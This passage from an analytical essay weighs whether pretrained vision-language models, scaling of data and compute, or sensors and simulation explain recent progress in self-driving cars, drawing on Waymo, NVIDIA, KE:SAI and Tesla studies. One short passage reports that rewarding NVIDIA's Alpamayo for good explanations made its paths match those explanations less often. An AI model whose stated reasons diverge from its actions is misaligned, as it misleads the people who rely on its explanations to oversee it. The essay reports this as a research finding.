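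But six hours is very little compared with the 203,117 hours in Waymo's internal planning dataset. A network that learns from so much driving may gain far less from web images. Hwang and colleagues don't report results for a network trained on the larger dataset from random weights, so we don't know how much pretraining helps a company that already has a large fleet.

A second comparison used Waymo's planning benchmark, with EMMA and the older models trained on the same public dataset. EMMA's error five seconds ahead was 0.68 metres, compared with 0.70 for MotionLM and 0.63 for Wayformer. EMMA did well to match MotionLM, because it had only cameras while MotionLM received boxes prepared with lidar and hindsight. But even with Gemini's general training, EMMA did not beat Wayformer, a specialised transformer from 2022. EMMA overtook Wayformer only after it also trained on the internal data,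 which the older models did not get. Its error then fell to 0.61 metres, or 0.54 with reasoning.

### Reasoning and joint training

Reasoning improved EMMA's planning by 6.7% on the internal data. Choosing a decision improved planning by 3.0% by itself and listing important objects improved it by 1.5%, while describing the weather and the road did not improve it.

Hwang and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether EMMA wrote its reasons before or after the path. Reasons written after the path can't influence it, so most of the benefit probably comes from training, where the extra labels teach the network which objects matter, much as UniAD's intermediate tasks did. The benefit is therefore weak evidence that writing out reasons on the road helps the car drive better.

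Joint training on planning, object detection and lane finding improved detection by 5.5% and lane finding by 2.4%. Planning improved by 1.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.8%, so joint training may have had no effect on the driving itself.

These scores are all open-loop, and scoring a plan by its distance from a human's path can reward the wrong behaviour. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) points out that a change of speed within the lane can score worse than swerving off the road. Suppose the human drives straight at 10 metres per second for four seconds. A plan that drives straight at 8 metres per second is safe, but its average error is four metres. A plan that keeps the human's speed but drifts sideways at 1 metre per second has an average error of two metres, and ends up four metres to the side, possibly on the pavement.

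Hwang and colleagues did not test EMMA in closed-loop driving, because generating realistic camera images for every action takes a lot of computation. They also list more basic limits. EMMA processes at most four frames, so it has no record of a cyclist who disappeared behind a van ten seconds ago. It can't use lidar or radar data, which general vision-language models aren't trained on. In one published failure, EMMA didn't detect a distant oncoming vehicle for a frame while it was planning to move left. A faster version, which leaves out the written reasons, produces three paths a second, so a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel 4.6 metres between one path and the next.

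As for the police officer, Understanding AI writes that the EMMA paper showed such models handle these situations much better than a modular system, but the paper's evidence is weaker than that. In one scene, a traffic controller waves the car on and EMMA's path goes through the junction. In others, EMMA slows for a dog and for a squirrel, an animal it had never been trained to detect. These examples show that EMMA can handle such scenes, but not how often it does, or how often a modular system gets them wrong.

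### NVIDIA's Alpamayo models

NVIDIA has an interest in large models because they need more of the processors it sells. Its Alpamayo line keeps the general model but adds parts designed for driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a system built on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about physical scenes. The system writes a short explanation that links what it detects to a decision. A separate network then produces the path by adjusting random numbers in five steps until they form accelerations and curves that a car can follow.

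That separate network made a large difference. NVIDIA compared it with a model of the same size, trained on the same data, that produced the path as tokens. In AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, the separate network raised the average distance between incidents that were the car's fault from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres. It also raised the share of paths with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%.

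Reasoning had a smaller effect. It cut the open-loop error on difficult scenes by about 12%, and the share of 75 simulated scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. But the distance between at-fault incidents rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres, which is within the margins of error. Writing the explanation also raised the time to compute a path from 29 to 99 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 1.4 metres in that time instead of 0.4.

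NVIDIA also tried rewarding the model for good explanations. The explanations' average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the model's paths moved further from the human driver's, and the share of paths that matched the explanation fell from 62% to 53%. A model can therefore learn to explain a scene better while driving slightly worse. A second reward, for driving as explained, raised the share of matching paths to 85%.

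Even the versions without reasoning start from pretrained weights, so these tests can't show how much the general pretraining contributed. They measure only what NVIDIA added to the general model.

NVIDIA announced the largest model in the line, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August 2026. It has 34 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts), of which 32 billion belong to the vision-language model and 2 billion to the network that produces the path. NVIDIA compares it with the previous version:

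| Measure | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 10 billion | 34 billion |
| Score on questions about driving scenes (LingoQA) | 74.2 | 79.2 |
| Path error on difficult scenes, best of six tries | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| AlpaSim score | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The new model answers questions noticeably better, but its paths are only five millimetres closer to the human's. Its simulator score rose by about 9%, but the margins of error overlap. On a separate test of reasoning about driving scenes, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433. This supports the claim that general training teaches a model a lot about what is happening on a road, but it is much less clear that better answers lead to better driving.

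### Distillation

A 34-billion-parameter model is too large for a car. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 68 gigabytes. NVIDIA therefore offers it as a teacher for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the large one.

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and the human driver in the recording waited behind it. The teacher model gives waiting a probability of 0.60, passing on the left 0.39 and mounting the pavement 0.01. Two student models both give waiting 0.70, but they split the remaining 0.30 differently between the other two options. Training on the recording uses the loss −ln q, where q is the probability the student gave to what the human did. Distillation uses −Σ p ln q, summed over all three options, where p is the teacher's probability for an option and q is the student's.

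| Student | Wait | Pass | Pavement | Loss from the recording | Loss from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

The recording contains only one answer, so it can't be used to tell the two students apart. The student that rarely chooses the pavement scores better when both are compared with the teacher's probabilities. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* also suggests training the student to reproduce the teacher's internal features, which can contain information that is missing from the chosen path.

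According to 日経ビジネス's report on an industry event in Japan, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), NVIDIA's Matt Cragun said that distillation and quantisation (storing each number with fewer bits) reduce the model to about 2 billion parameters for the car. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presented Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model meant for onboard computers.

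The small model learns the large model's answers only for the scenes it trains on, and with a seventeenth of the parameters it can't retain everything the large model learned. If the distillation data include few scenes with police officers, the small model may lose the knowledge that was the reason for using the large one. Results for Alpamayo 2 Super therefore may not predict how a car running the small model would drive.

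Cragun also described how the car would use the small model. A conventional driving system and the reasoning model each propose a path, and an arbiter evaluates both and chooses one in real time. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes it harder to tell how much the pretrained model contributes. If such a car obeyed an officer's signal, general knowledge would deserve the credit only if the arbiter had picked the reasoning model's path. The arbiter could also reject the correct path if it treated the red light as binding. To measure the model's contribution, outsiders would need to know how often the arbiter picks each path, and in which scenes.

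### A small model that beat Alpamayo 1.5

The strongest evidence against the pretraining view comes from a much smaller model. KE:SAI is a research group that organises a driving challenge in AlpaSim with NVIDIA. In November 2026 it released py123d_garage, which includes the code, data and trained weights for a camera-only driving model with 68 million parameters. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that the model trained in less than a day on eight graphics processors and scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. KE:SAI promotes open models and was reporting on its own, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test.

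The model learned from about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with 80,000 hours of NVIDIA's own data for Alpamayo 1. It has no language model and doesn't reason in words. It does contain transformers, which combine the camera features with a map seen from above and generate the car's path.

KE:SAI credits much of the result to keeping the network from learning shortcuts. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a network can predict a car's future speed quite well by copying its current speed. A network that does this will brake too late when the car ahead slows. KE:SAI first trained the network on perception alone, then added planning and the car's speed, and finally added points along the intended route. Even then, it left out all the route points in about three-quarters of the training examples, so that the network still had to rely on the camera to drive.

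The first stage, which KE:SAI calls "pretraining", uses labelled driving scenes rather than material from the web. This doesn't establish what weights the image encoder started with. Developers often begin with a network trained on ordinary photographs. If KE:SAI did so, its model also benefited from general pretraining, though of a kind that takes much less compute. The result is evidence that a large vision-language model isn't necessary, but it doesn't settle whether general images help.

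The simulator may also fail to test what large models do best. AlpaSim reconstructs recorded drives and renders new camera views as the car moves. In the evaluation in *Alpamayo-R1*, each scene lasted 20 seconds and ended at the first incident. Other road users followed their recorded paths without reacting to the car. NVIDIA also excluded incidents after the car had moved more than four metres from the recorded path, because the images become unreliable there. A car that turns round in front of a fire would soon pass that limit, so the evaluation would not count any later incident.

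About seven hours of KE:SAI's training data came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have given its model a slight advantage. Even so, if a billion-parameter vision-language model greatly improved everyday driving, KE:SAI's smaller model should not have beaten it. Large models may still help in rare scenes, but a fair test of that would need hundreds of such scenes.

### Learning to see and learning to drive

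Other recent work suggests that general pretraining helps more with perception than with driving. In *Driving on Registers* (2026), Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, most of them at the car-parts supplier Valeo, combined a pretrained image transformer with two small networks, one to propose paths and one to score them. The system used no language model, and it matched or beat strong rivals on three benchmarks, one of them closed-loop.

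*DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) separated perception from driving more sharply. For perception, Wang distilled several general image models into one network, using raw images without task-specific labels. For driving, a teacher with full information about the traffic learned by trial and reward in simulations built from real recordings. A camera-only model then learned to imitate the teacher, and it achieved the best results on three benchmarks without training on any human's path. In a separate planning test, the teacher scored higher than a replay of the human drivers.

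In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues trained simulated drivers without any human driving data, by having them share artificial roads with one another. These drivers came close to the best results on planning benchmarks they had never trained on. These benchmarks supply the positions of other road users, so they don't test whether a system can recognise an officer or a fire. But for ordinary yielding and merging, simulated practice seems to work about as well as anything learned from the internet.

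### New cities

Companies also cite general knowledge to explain why their cars adapt to new places. Wayve's quick moves into new markets could be an example, although Kendall credits much of that speed to varied training data. At the Japanese event, the start-up Turing showed its system driving in places where it had done no extra training, and on snow in Nagano. Turing chose these demonstrations, and 日経ビジネス gives no failure rate for them.

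Varied driving data could also explain Turing's results, and even a careful test may not separate its effect from that of general pretraining. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 only in regions it had kept out of the training data, which is a good way to measure transfer. But the training data came from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries, so the test regions may have contained little that was new. Momenta, a Chinese supplier of driving software, says its R7 model acquires physical common sense through pretraining, but that pretraining uses huge amounts of recorded driving. To show that general pretraining on internet data made the difference, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it, on the same driving data, and compare the two versions in a city that neither had encountered.

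### Too late for the early gains

Large vision-language models can't have caused Waymo's early progress, which came before they existed. Waymo was running driverless taxis in Phoenix and San Francisco by 2022, and its injury-crash rate has been low since its earliest published results. EMMA appeared in October 2024 as a research prototype, and Waymo didn't describe a Gemini-trained component in the software that drives its fleet until December 2025. The company may have used the component earlier, but not in 2020 or 2022.

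Pretraining on photographs was common in computer vision well before 2020, so it may have been necessary for the gains, but it can't easily explain why they came when they did. Waymo's MoST experiments suggest that better image models might account for part of the improvement, although those experiments date from 2024.

General pretraining is a more plausible cause of recent gains, such as Waymo's expansion since the end of 2024. If it helps mainly in strange scenes, crash rates may barely change, because a robotaxi that can't interpret a scene usually stops. It should have more effect on how often cars block a street or request advice from a remote worker. Comparing those figures from before and after Waymo added the Gemini-trained component would be a good test, but Waymo has not said when it made the change.

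## The view that more data and compute made the difference

Some people credit the growth in training data and computing power for the improvement in self-driving cars. They argue that any adequate network design improves predictably as developers add data, parameters and compute, so the choice of design matters less. *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up*, a newsletter article, says, "You can turn data and compute into performance improvements." In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues trained DAVE-2 on examples from about 72 hours of driving. Nine years later Waymo used 447,000 hours for a single research study, roughly 6,000 times as much.

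The idea doesn't depend on transformers. Baniodeh and colleagues cite 2017 work by Hestness and colleagues, who studied translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. They found that error falls as a power of the amount of training data across several network designs. Under a pure power law, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. Researchers call a curve fitted to such results a scaling law, and they can use it to forecast how well a large model will do before they train it.

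### Waymo's 84 models

Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether driving follows a scaling law by training 84 versions of their traffic forecaster, a descendant of MotionLM, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The data came from nearly six million drives with Waymo's safety drivers at the wheel, totaling 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping windows to produce 541 million training examples.

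The loss they measured is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the movement a road user actually made. With MotionLM's vocabulary of 169 movements, a model that spreads its guesses evenly has a loss of 5.13. A model that always gives the true movement a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Baniodeh and colleagues describe the effect of scale on the loss with this formula:

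L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Suppose an oncoming car gives way half the time in situations that look identical to the model. Even a perfect model can then only assign each outcome a probability of one half, so its average loss on that prediction can't fall below 0.69.

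A fixed amount of compute can train a small model on many examples or a large model on few. Baniodeh and colleagues chose seven compute budgets, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest, and trained models of many sizes at each. For each budget, the graph of loss against model size formed a U, because the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest used up the budget after too few examples. The bottom of the U gives the best size for that budget. Across the seven budgets, the best size grew in proportion to C^0.63, where C is the compute, and the best number of examples grew in proportion to C^0.44.

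| | Exponent | Growth for ten times the compute | Range allowed by the margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.63 ± 0.08 | 4.3 times | 3.5 to 5.1 times |
| Training examples | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 2.8 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |

A developer whose best model needed 447,000 hours of driving would therefore want about 1.2 million hours to make good use of ten times the compute.

The exponents in the table are not α and β, but they are related to them. If compute is proportional to N × D, minimising the loss for a fixed C gives:

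N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The two exponents should then add up to 1. The measured exponents add up to 1.07, which is within the margins of error, and their ratio implies that β is about 1.4 times α. The data term therefore falls faster than the model-size term when the dataset and model grow by the same proportion, so a developer with a growing budget has to enlarge the model faster than the dataset to keep the two terms in balance.

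### Small models and a possible floor

At the same compute budget, the best of these forecasters is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needs correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that models have to process a lot of uneventful driving to learn the rarer manoeuvres, and that driving may require less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning than language does. They did not test either explanation. The forecasters' small size fits KE:SAI's result, where a model with 68 million parameters beat one with about 10 billion. But Waymo's forecasters receive boxes and road lines as input, and a model that has to interpret camera images may need to be larger.

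Adding parameters without enough data does little to improve a model. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), a study of similar motion models, found that beyond a certain model size, doubling the parameters improved accuracy by only 2%, and the model showed signs of memorising its training examples.

Waymo's curve also bends on a graph with logarithmic axes, where a pure power law would be a straight line. Baniodeh and colleagues got a much better fit by adding a constant to the power law, giving L(C) = aC^b + L∞, where L is the loss, C is compute and b is negative. The loss may therefore be approaching a floor, L∞. If, for example, the floor were 1.0, the loss were now 1.2, and every tenfold increase in compute halved the distance between them, the next three tenfold increases would cut the loss by 8%, 5% and 2%.

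If the floor reflects how unpredictable people are in traffic, no network can get below it. But Baniodeh and colleagues think the more likely causes are the limited dataset, the overlap between examples, and the basic set of features that the models receive from perception. If missing features are the cause, more compute won't help much, and the remedy is to pass on more information than boxes contain, as supporters of end-to-end training propose.

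### From better forecasts to better driving

To find out whether larger models also drive better, Baniodeh and colleagues ran the planner versions in 30-second simulated scenes chosen to be interesting and varied. They counted a scene as a failure if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. They tuned the planners to be about equally assertive so that differences in driving style would not distort the comparison. Failures fell as the compute used for the original training rose, along a curve similar to the one for the loss.

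This is the best public evidence that scale improves both driving and forecasts. However, the published failure count combines collisions with two kinds of departure from the human driver's pace. A planner could therefore lower its count by matching human speeds more closely, without crashing less often.

Waymo's public summary of the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), goes further than the study itself. It concludes that more data and compute can improve "real-world" performance, and that developers can begin to know this "with certainty". The study took place entirely in simulation, and Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed, so its crash record doesn't show a power law either.

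### NVIDIA's 8,192 hours

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of network at NVIDIA. It processes camera images with a convolutional network, uses attention to combine the result with the car's motion and a command such as "turn", and outputs one path for the next three seconds. They trained it on ten datasets, each twice the size of the one before, ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours. The data came from more than ten countries.

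The error kept falling as the data grew. Between 4,096 and 8,192 hours of data, the average distance between the predicted and true positions after three seconds fell 2.6%, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. A system that processes images with a convolutional network can therefore also improve steadily with data, although this one used attention for part of its processing.

The returns were diminishing, however. Naumann and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate how much more driving it would take to improve on the 8,192-hour result:

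| Further cut in error | Extra hours needed | Compared with the 8,192 hours already used |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 | Half as much again |
| 3% | About 29,000 | 3.5 times as much |
| 5% | About 273,000 | 33 times as much |

The curve is y = 0.543 + 1.358x^−0.396, where x is the number of hours and y is the error as a fraction of its highest value. At 8,192 hours, y is 0.581, so even unlimited data would cut the error by only another 7%. These estimates are probably optimistic, because a curve that Naumann and colleagues fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

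That floor was due to the network rather than to driving itself. When Naumann and colleagues roughly doubled the size of the convolutional network, it matched the smaller one's accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. The bend in Waymo's curve therefore doesn't necessarily mark a limit for other models.

In closed-loop driving, the gains stopped much earlier. Naumann and colleagues used two simulated motorway scenes with little traffic, where the car mainly had to stay in its lane. The average distance it drove before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre. They tried larger planning networks and made the training images look more like the simulator's, but neither helped. They suspect distribution shift was partly the cause.

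NVIDIA sells processors, so it had no commercial reason to report that more training had stopped helping. Still, two motorway scenes are too few to outweigh Waymo's closed-loop result. The planners also had different tasks, since Waymo's received boxes and road lines while NVIDIA's had to interpret computer-generated images.

### Larger perception models and late warnings

Waymo extended its scaling research to perception in May 2026. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained object detectors with 25 million to 483 million parameters on up to 50 million examples, drawn from 169,000 hours of camera, lidar and radar recordings. More parameters and more data both lowered the loss, but with diminishing returns, and the loss did not follow a regular power law as it does in language models. With the same amount of compute, a smaller model trained on more data did better than a larger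 model trained on less.

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why extra data brought smaller and smaller gains. Another model had labelled most of the objects, so the quality of its labels limited what the detectors could learn. Driving data are also repetitive, even across separate recordings. When they tested larger models, they enlarged only the transformer at the core of the system and kept the other parts fixed, including the convolutional networks that process the images. Those parts may have limited the larger models' performance.

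Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, studied what a smaller transformer learns as its training data grow. They trained it to imitate human driving in Waymo's public recordings. Its driving in simulation improved with more data but levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours. They also trained simple classifiers to read other vehicles' future positions from the transformer's internal numbers. With more data, the transformer got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions it still picked out the dangerous vehicle too late. When they removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier, it drove worse, so it had partly relied on irrelevant traffic.

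Fifty hours is tiny compared with Waymo's dataset, and much more data might correct these faults. But the experiment shows how a model's average score can improve while the model still performs poorly in the seconds before a crash, because those seconds are too rare in recordings to affect the average much. Jeon and colleagues also found that correcting the transformer's internal forecasts made its plans safer, so the late warnings affected its planning.

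### Which miles are worth most

All these results suggest that how useful a mile of driving is as training data varies. Li and colleagues at Waymo measured the effect of better labels using a detection score out of 100. A 96-million-parameter model trained only on Waymo's small public dataset scored 66.8. Training it first on the 50 million automatically labelled examples raised the score to 71.5, and adding 600,000 segments labelled by people raised it to 75.7. The human-labelled set therefore added 4.2 points, almost as much as the 4.7 points added by the automatically labelled set, which was about 80 times larger.

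The choice of scenes matters too. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, developed a way to choose training clips in research at NVIDIA. They sort clips into groups, for example by city, and run small trials to estimate how much n clips from each group would raise a driving score:

gain(n) = a(1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here a is the most that a group can contribute, and τ sets how quickly its benefit runs out. The method adds clips one at a time from the group with the largest next gain. Suppose quiet suburbs have a = 2 and τ = 200, while busy city streets have a = 4 and τ = 1,000. The first suburban clip adds 0.01 points and the first city clip adds 0.004. After 183 suburban clips, the next one also adds only 0.004, and from then on the method adds five city clips for every suburban one.

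A driving model trained on clips chosen this way matched its full-dataset score with 42% fewer clips. The method also beat simpler selection methods with up to 82% fewer added clips. The public datasets in these tests contained at most about 90 hours, so the reduction might differ for a company with millions of hours.

Developers can also make more use of each drive's recordings. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on the movements of other road users, but not those of Waymo's own car, then tested how well the models predicted the car's movements. Ten miles of other road users' driving helped as much as two to three miles of the car's own. At that rate, a car that drives a mile alongside eight others collects the equivalent of about two extra miles of its own driving. Waymo's cars made all the recordings, so footage from other sources may help less. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) proposes training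 models to predict how the scene will change as well as what the driver did, and argues that this increases the benefit of adding data.

### Tesla's ten billion miles

Tesla's fleet is the usual example of a data advantage. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy called the fleet's output a "Niagara Falls of data". Teslarati reports his figure as 500 years of driving every day, which is about 4.4 million hours, or ten times the whole dataset in Waymo's scaling study. Under Waymo's exponents, the optimal dataset for a developer with a hundred times Waymo's compute would be about 3.4 million hours, less than Tesla's fleet produces in a day. The exponents may not apply to Tesla's very different network, but the comparison suggests that Tesla is unlikely to run short of ordinary driving data.

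The fleet is more valuable as a source of rare events. The 5.6 million miles in Waymo's study would contain about six examples of something that happens once in a million miles. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that by late April 2026, Tesla's customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with Full Self-Driving on, up from 14 million at the start of the year. At that rate, they would encounter an event that rare about 200 times a week.

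Tesla still has to find those events. Elluswamy said the fleet generates more data than Tesla could store, and a random sample would be mostly "boring highway driving". Tesla therefore uses preset triggers and small networks that detect particular kinds of scene. It also compares its driving model's predictions with what happened next. This can find events that nobody thought to list, but it can miss cases where the model and the human driver make the same mistake.

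Elluswamy also argued that broad data help the system drive in unfamiliar places. In the June version of *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he said Tesla had "literally zero China data" when it first released the software there. He showed a clip of a car reversing along a mountain road to let another pass. This is an impressive example of transfer, but he chose the clips and gave no failure rate.

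Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving requires roughly 10 billion miles of training data. According to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), he was responding to a discussion of NVIDIA's plans in which Tesla's supporters had argued that NVIDIA was far behind on real-world training. A high threshold suited Tesla because it had far more miles of data than its rivals.

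Tesla's own count soon passed that threshold. Carscoops reports 10.03 billion miles, including more than 3.7 billion in cities, and adds that Tesla had still not delivered an unsupervised version to its customers. The count is also a poor test of Musk's claim, because he wrote about training data and the count covers miles driven with the system on. Tesla trains on only a selection of what its fleet records.

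Tesla's robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles by 2 December 2026, according to the company. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the figure included supervised driving. Waymo covers that distance in about two and a half weeks. Waymo built its lead in driverless service with far fewer miles than Tesla's customers have driven, so mileage alone can't explain the gap between the two companies. Tesla's data may explain much of the improvement in its own system, and a company without lidar may need more data to reach the same level.

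Waymo argues that driverless miles are better than supervised ones. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone "a false summit", and argues that driving without a human exposes situations that supervising drivers might unconsciously smooth over. This argument favors Waymo, which has far more driverless miles than Tesla. But Waymo's scaling study used only manual driving by safety drivers, so driverless miles may be more useful for finding a system's faults than for teaching it to drive.

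### Computing power in the data centre and the car

Published studies only partly show how training compute has grown. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, a 2024 study of a similar forecaster used budgets of up to 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. Their own budgets ran from about 10^18 to more than 10^20, and the STELLAR experiments used more than 10^22 in total. These studies cover different tasks, and none reports how much compute a company used for the software in its cars.

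The car's computer imposes a tighter limit. In his June talk, Elluswamy pointed out that Tesla's network takes in far more tokens than a language model in a data centre, but runs on a computer with little power to spare. He said that Tesla uses both of the car's processors together when both are working, so the second adds capability as well as being a backup. He also argued that a network needs enough capacity to learn every situation at once, or engineers face a "whack-a-mole problem", in which fixing one fault creates another. Tesla has put several generations of its computer into cars, so comparing older and newer ones could help show how much extra onboard computing power improves driving.

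Developers can bring some of the benefit of large-scale training to a small computer. Waymo's largest forecaster has 118 million parameters and would take up only 0.24 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with 68 gigabytes for Alpamayo 2 Super. Li and colleagues used their best detector to train one with 25 million parameters, a method called distillation. It scored 4.7% higher than an identical model trained for the same number of steps on human labels alone.

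A faster onboard computer can also improve forecasts without new training. Baniodeh and colleagues sampled between 8 and 1,024 possible futures from the same model and found that its forecasts improved as the number rose. With enough extra samples, a small model could compete with a larger one. The benefit eventually diminished, and beyond that point, taking fewer samples from a larger model gave better forecasts for the same compute.

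### Dividing the credit between scale and design

All 84 of Waymo's models belong to one transformer family. The study shows what happens when a developer enlarges the models in that family, but it includes no other design, so it is not evidence for or against transformers. A comparison would require training models of each design on the same data and plotting a separate curve for each design.

Suppose an older design always needs three times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same loss, and the industry's training compute has grown 300-fold. Together, the new design and the added compute are equivalent to a 900-fold increase in compute for the older design. On a logarithmic scale, which suits a power law, design accounts for 16% of the progress and compute for 84%. This division holds only if the factor of three stays constant. If the older design levels off sooner, the transformer's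 advantage grows with compute, and the share of credit again depends on which change came first.

*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) argues that researchers can't isolate the effect of driving data in large video models because companies keep pretraining details secret. The study avoids this problem by using video models trained from scratch on driving data alone.

Waymo says that replacing many specialised modules with a few large models allowed it to benefit from the scaling laws that had driven progress in language models. If so, collecting more data would not have helped much until the software could make use of it. To find out how much the older software limited its progress, Waymo could train its 2019 networks on its current data, with as much compute as it now uses.

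## The view that sensors, simulation and testing made the difference

A better network or a larger dataset can make a car drive well without making it safe enough to drive alone. Waymo argues that modern AI quickly produces an impressive demonstration, but that removing the driver depends on everything around the model. Only two of the ten lessons Waymo published in August 2026 are mainly about the driving model. They favour a few large models and using a vision-language model. The other eight concern sensors, maps, an independent check on each path, simulation, automated evaluation, release decisions, the reuse of fleet data and driverless experience.

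Dolgov made the same case on Cheeky Pint. He said a model like the EMMA prototype will drive "pretty darn well" in normal conditions. In his view, that may be enough for driver assistance, but it is "orders of magnitude" short of what full autonomy requires.

Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. It has a 98% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without one. In a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, the system would make about 4,000 dangerous mistakes a week. A supervising driver could correct most of them, but a driverless car has nobody to correct them.

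Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Neither he nor Dolgov gave failure rates. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators and rivals to adopt also favour a company with a long head start.

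### Replies from Tesla and Wayve

Tesla's best reply is that it has removed the driver from some cars without using lidar. Its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no safety monitor in the week ending 18 October 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo had averaged about 406,000 miles a week there in the spring. Nationally, however, Waymo averaged 3.9 million, seven times Tesla's best week of 558,000.

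Half a million miles a week is still far more than a demonstration, but it doesn't establish how safe the cars are. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports Tesla's description of its record up to July. "Notable" is a loose term, and the distance was too short for a clean record to prove much. Tesla's example also answers only part of Waymo's argument, because Tesla has done without lidar but relies heavily on simulation and whole-system testing.

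Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argues that pre-programmed safety logic tends to fail in unforeseen situations, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when they are unsure what will happen next (IT之家, *伦敦自动驾驶公司Wayve成海外资本新宠儿*, 2026, summarising a Reuters report). This is a good objection to a list of fixed rules. It applies less clearly to Waymo's validation layer, which enforces physical limits and traffic laws but, according to Waymo, also uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

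Wayve has not yet shown that learned caution is enough without a human driver. Its London cars operate under private-hire licences, which require a person to drive. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Britain opened a route to driverless permits in May 2026, but Wayve's service did not use it.

### How small errors grow

Much of Waymo's case for simulation is that a model that learns only by imitating recorded human driving gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, as in the earlier example of a car that drifts two centimetres at every frame.

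Suppose such a model makes ten decisions a second, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong. If it recovers immediately from every error, it averages 0.06 bad decisions in a minute of driving. In the worst case, the first error puts the car in a situation missing from the recordings, and every later decision is wrong too. The expected number of bad decisions is then about εT²/2, where ε is the chance of error and T is the number of decisions. That is 18 bad decisions in one minute and 72 in two. Real systems fall between the two cases.

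More recordings don't easily solve this. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo found that 30 million examples were not enough for complex driving. They altered recorded drives to create collisions and departures from the road, then penalized the model for such events during training. The resulting model drove a real car. Waymo was therefore working on the problem by changing the training four years before Wayformer.

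*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a second weakness, causal confusion, in which a model relies on cues that accompany the right action but aren't a reason for it. KE:SAI guarded against one case, in which a network copies its current speed and so brakes too late.

### Learning from consequences

In closed-loop reinforcement learning, the model drives in simulation and receives rewards for what happens. Training tries to increase the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

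G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number slightly below one. The DriveZero system described below uses γ = 0.99 and makes five decisions a second, so a crash ten seconds away still counts 61% as much as an immediate one. A second network estimates the return from the current situation. Training makes an action more likely if its return is higher than this estimate, and less likely if it is lower.

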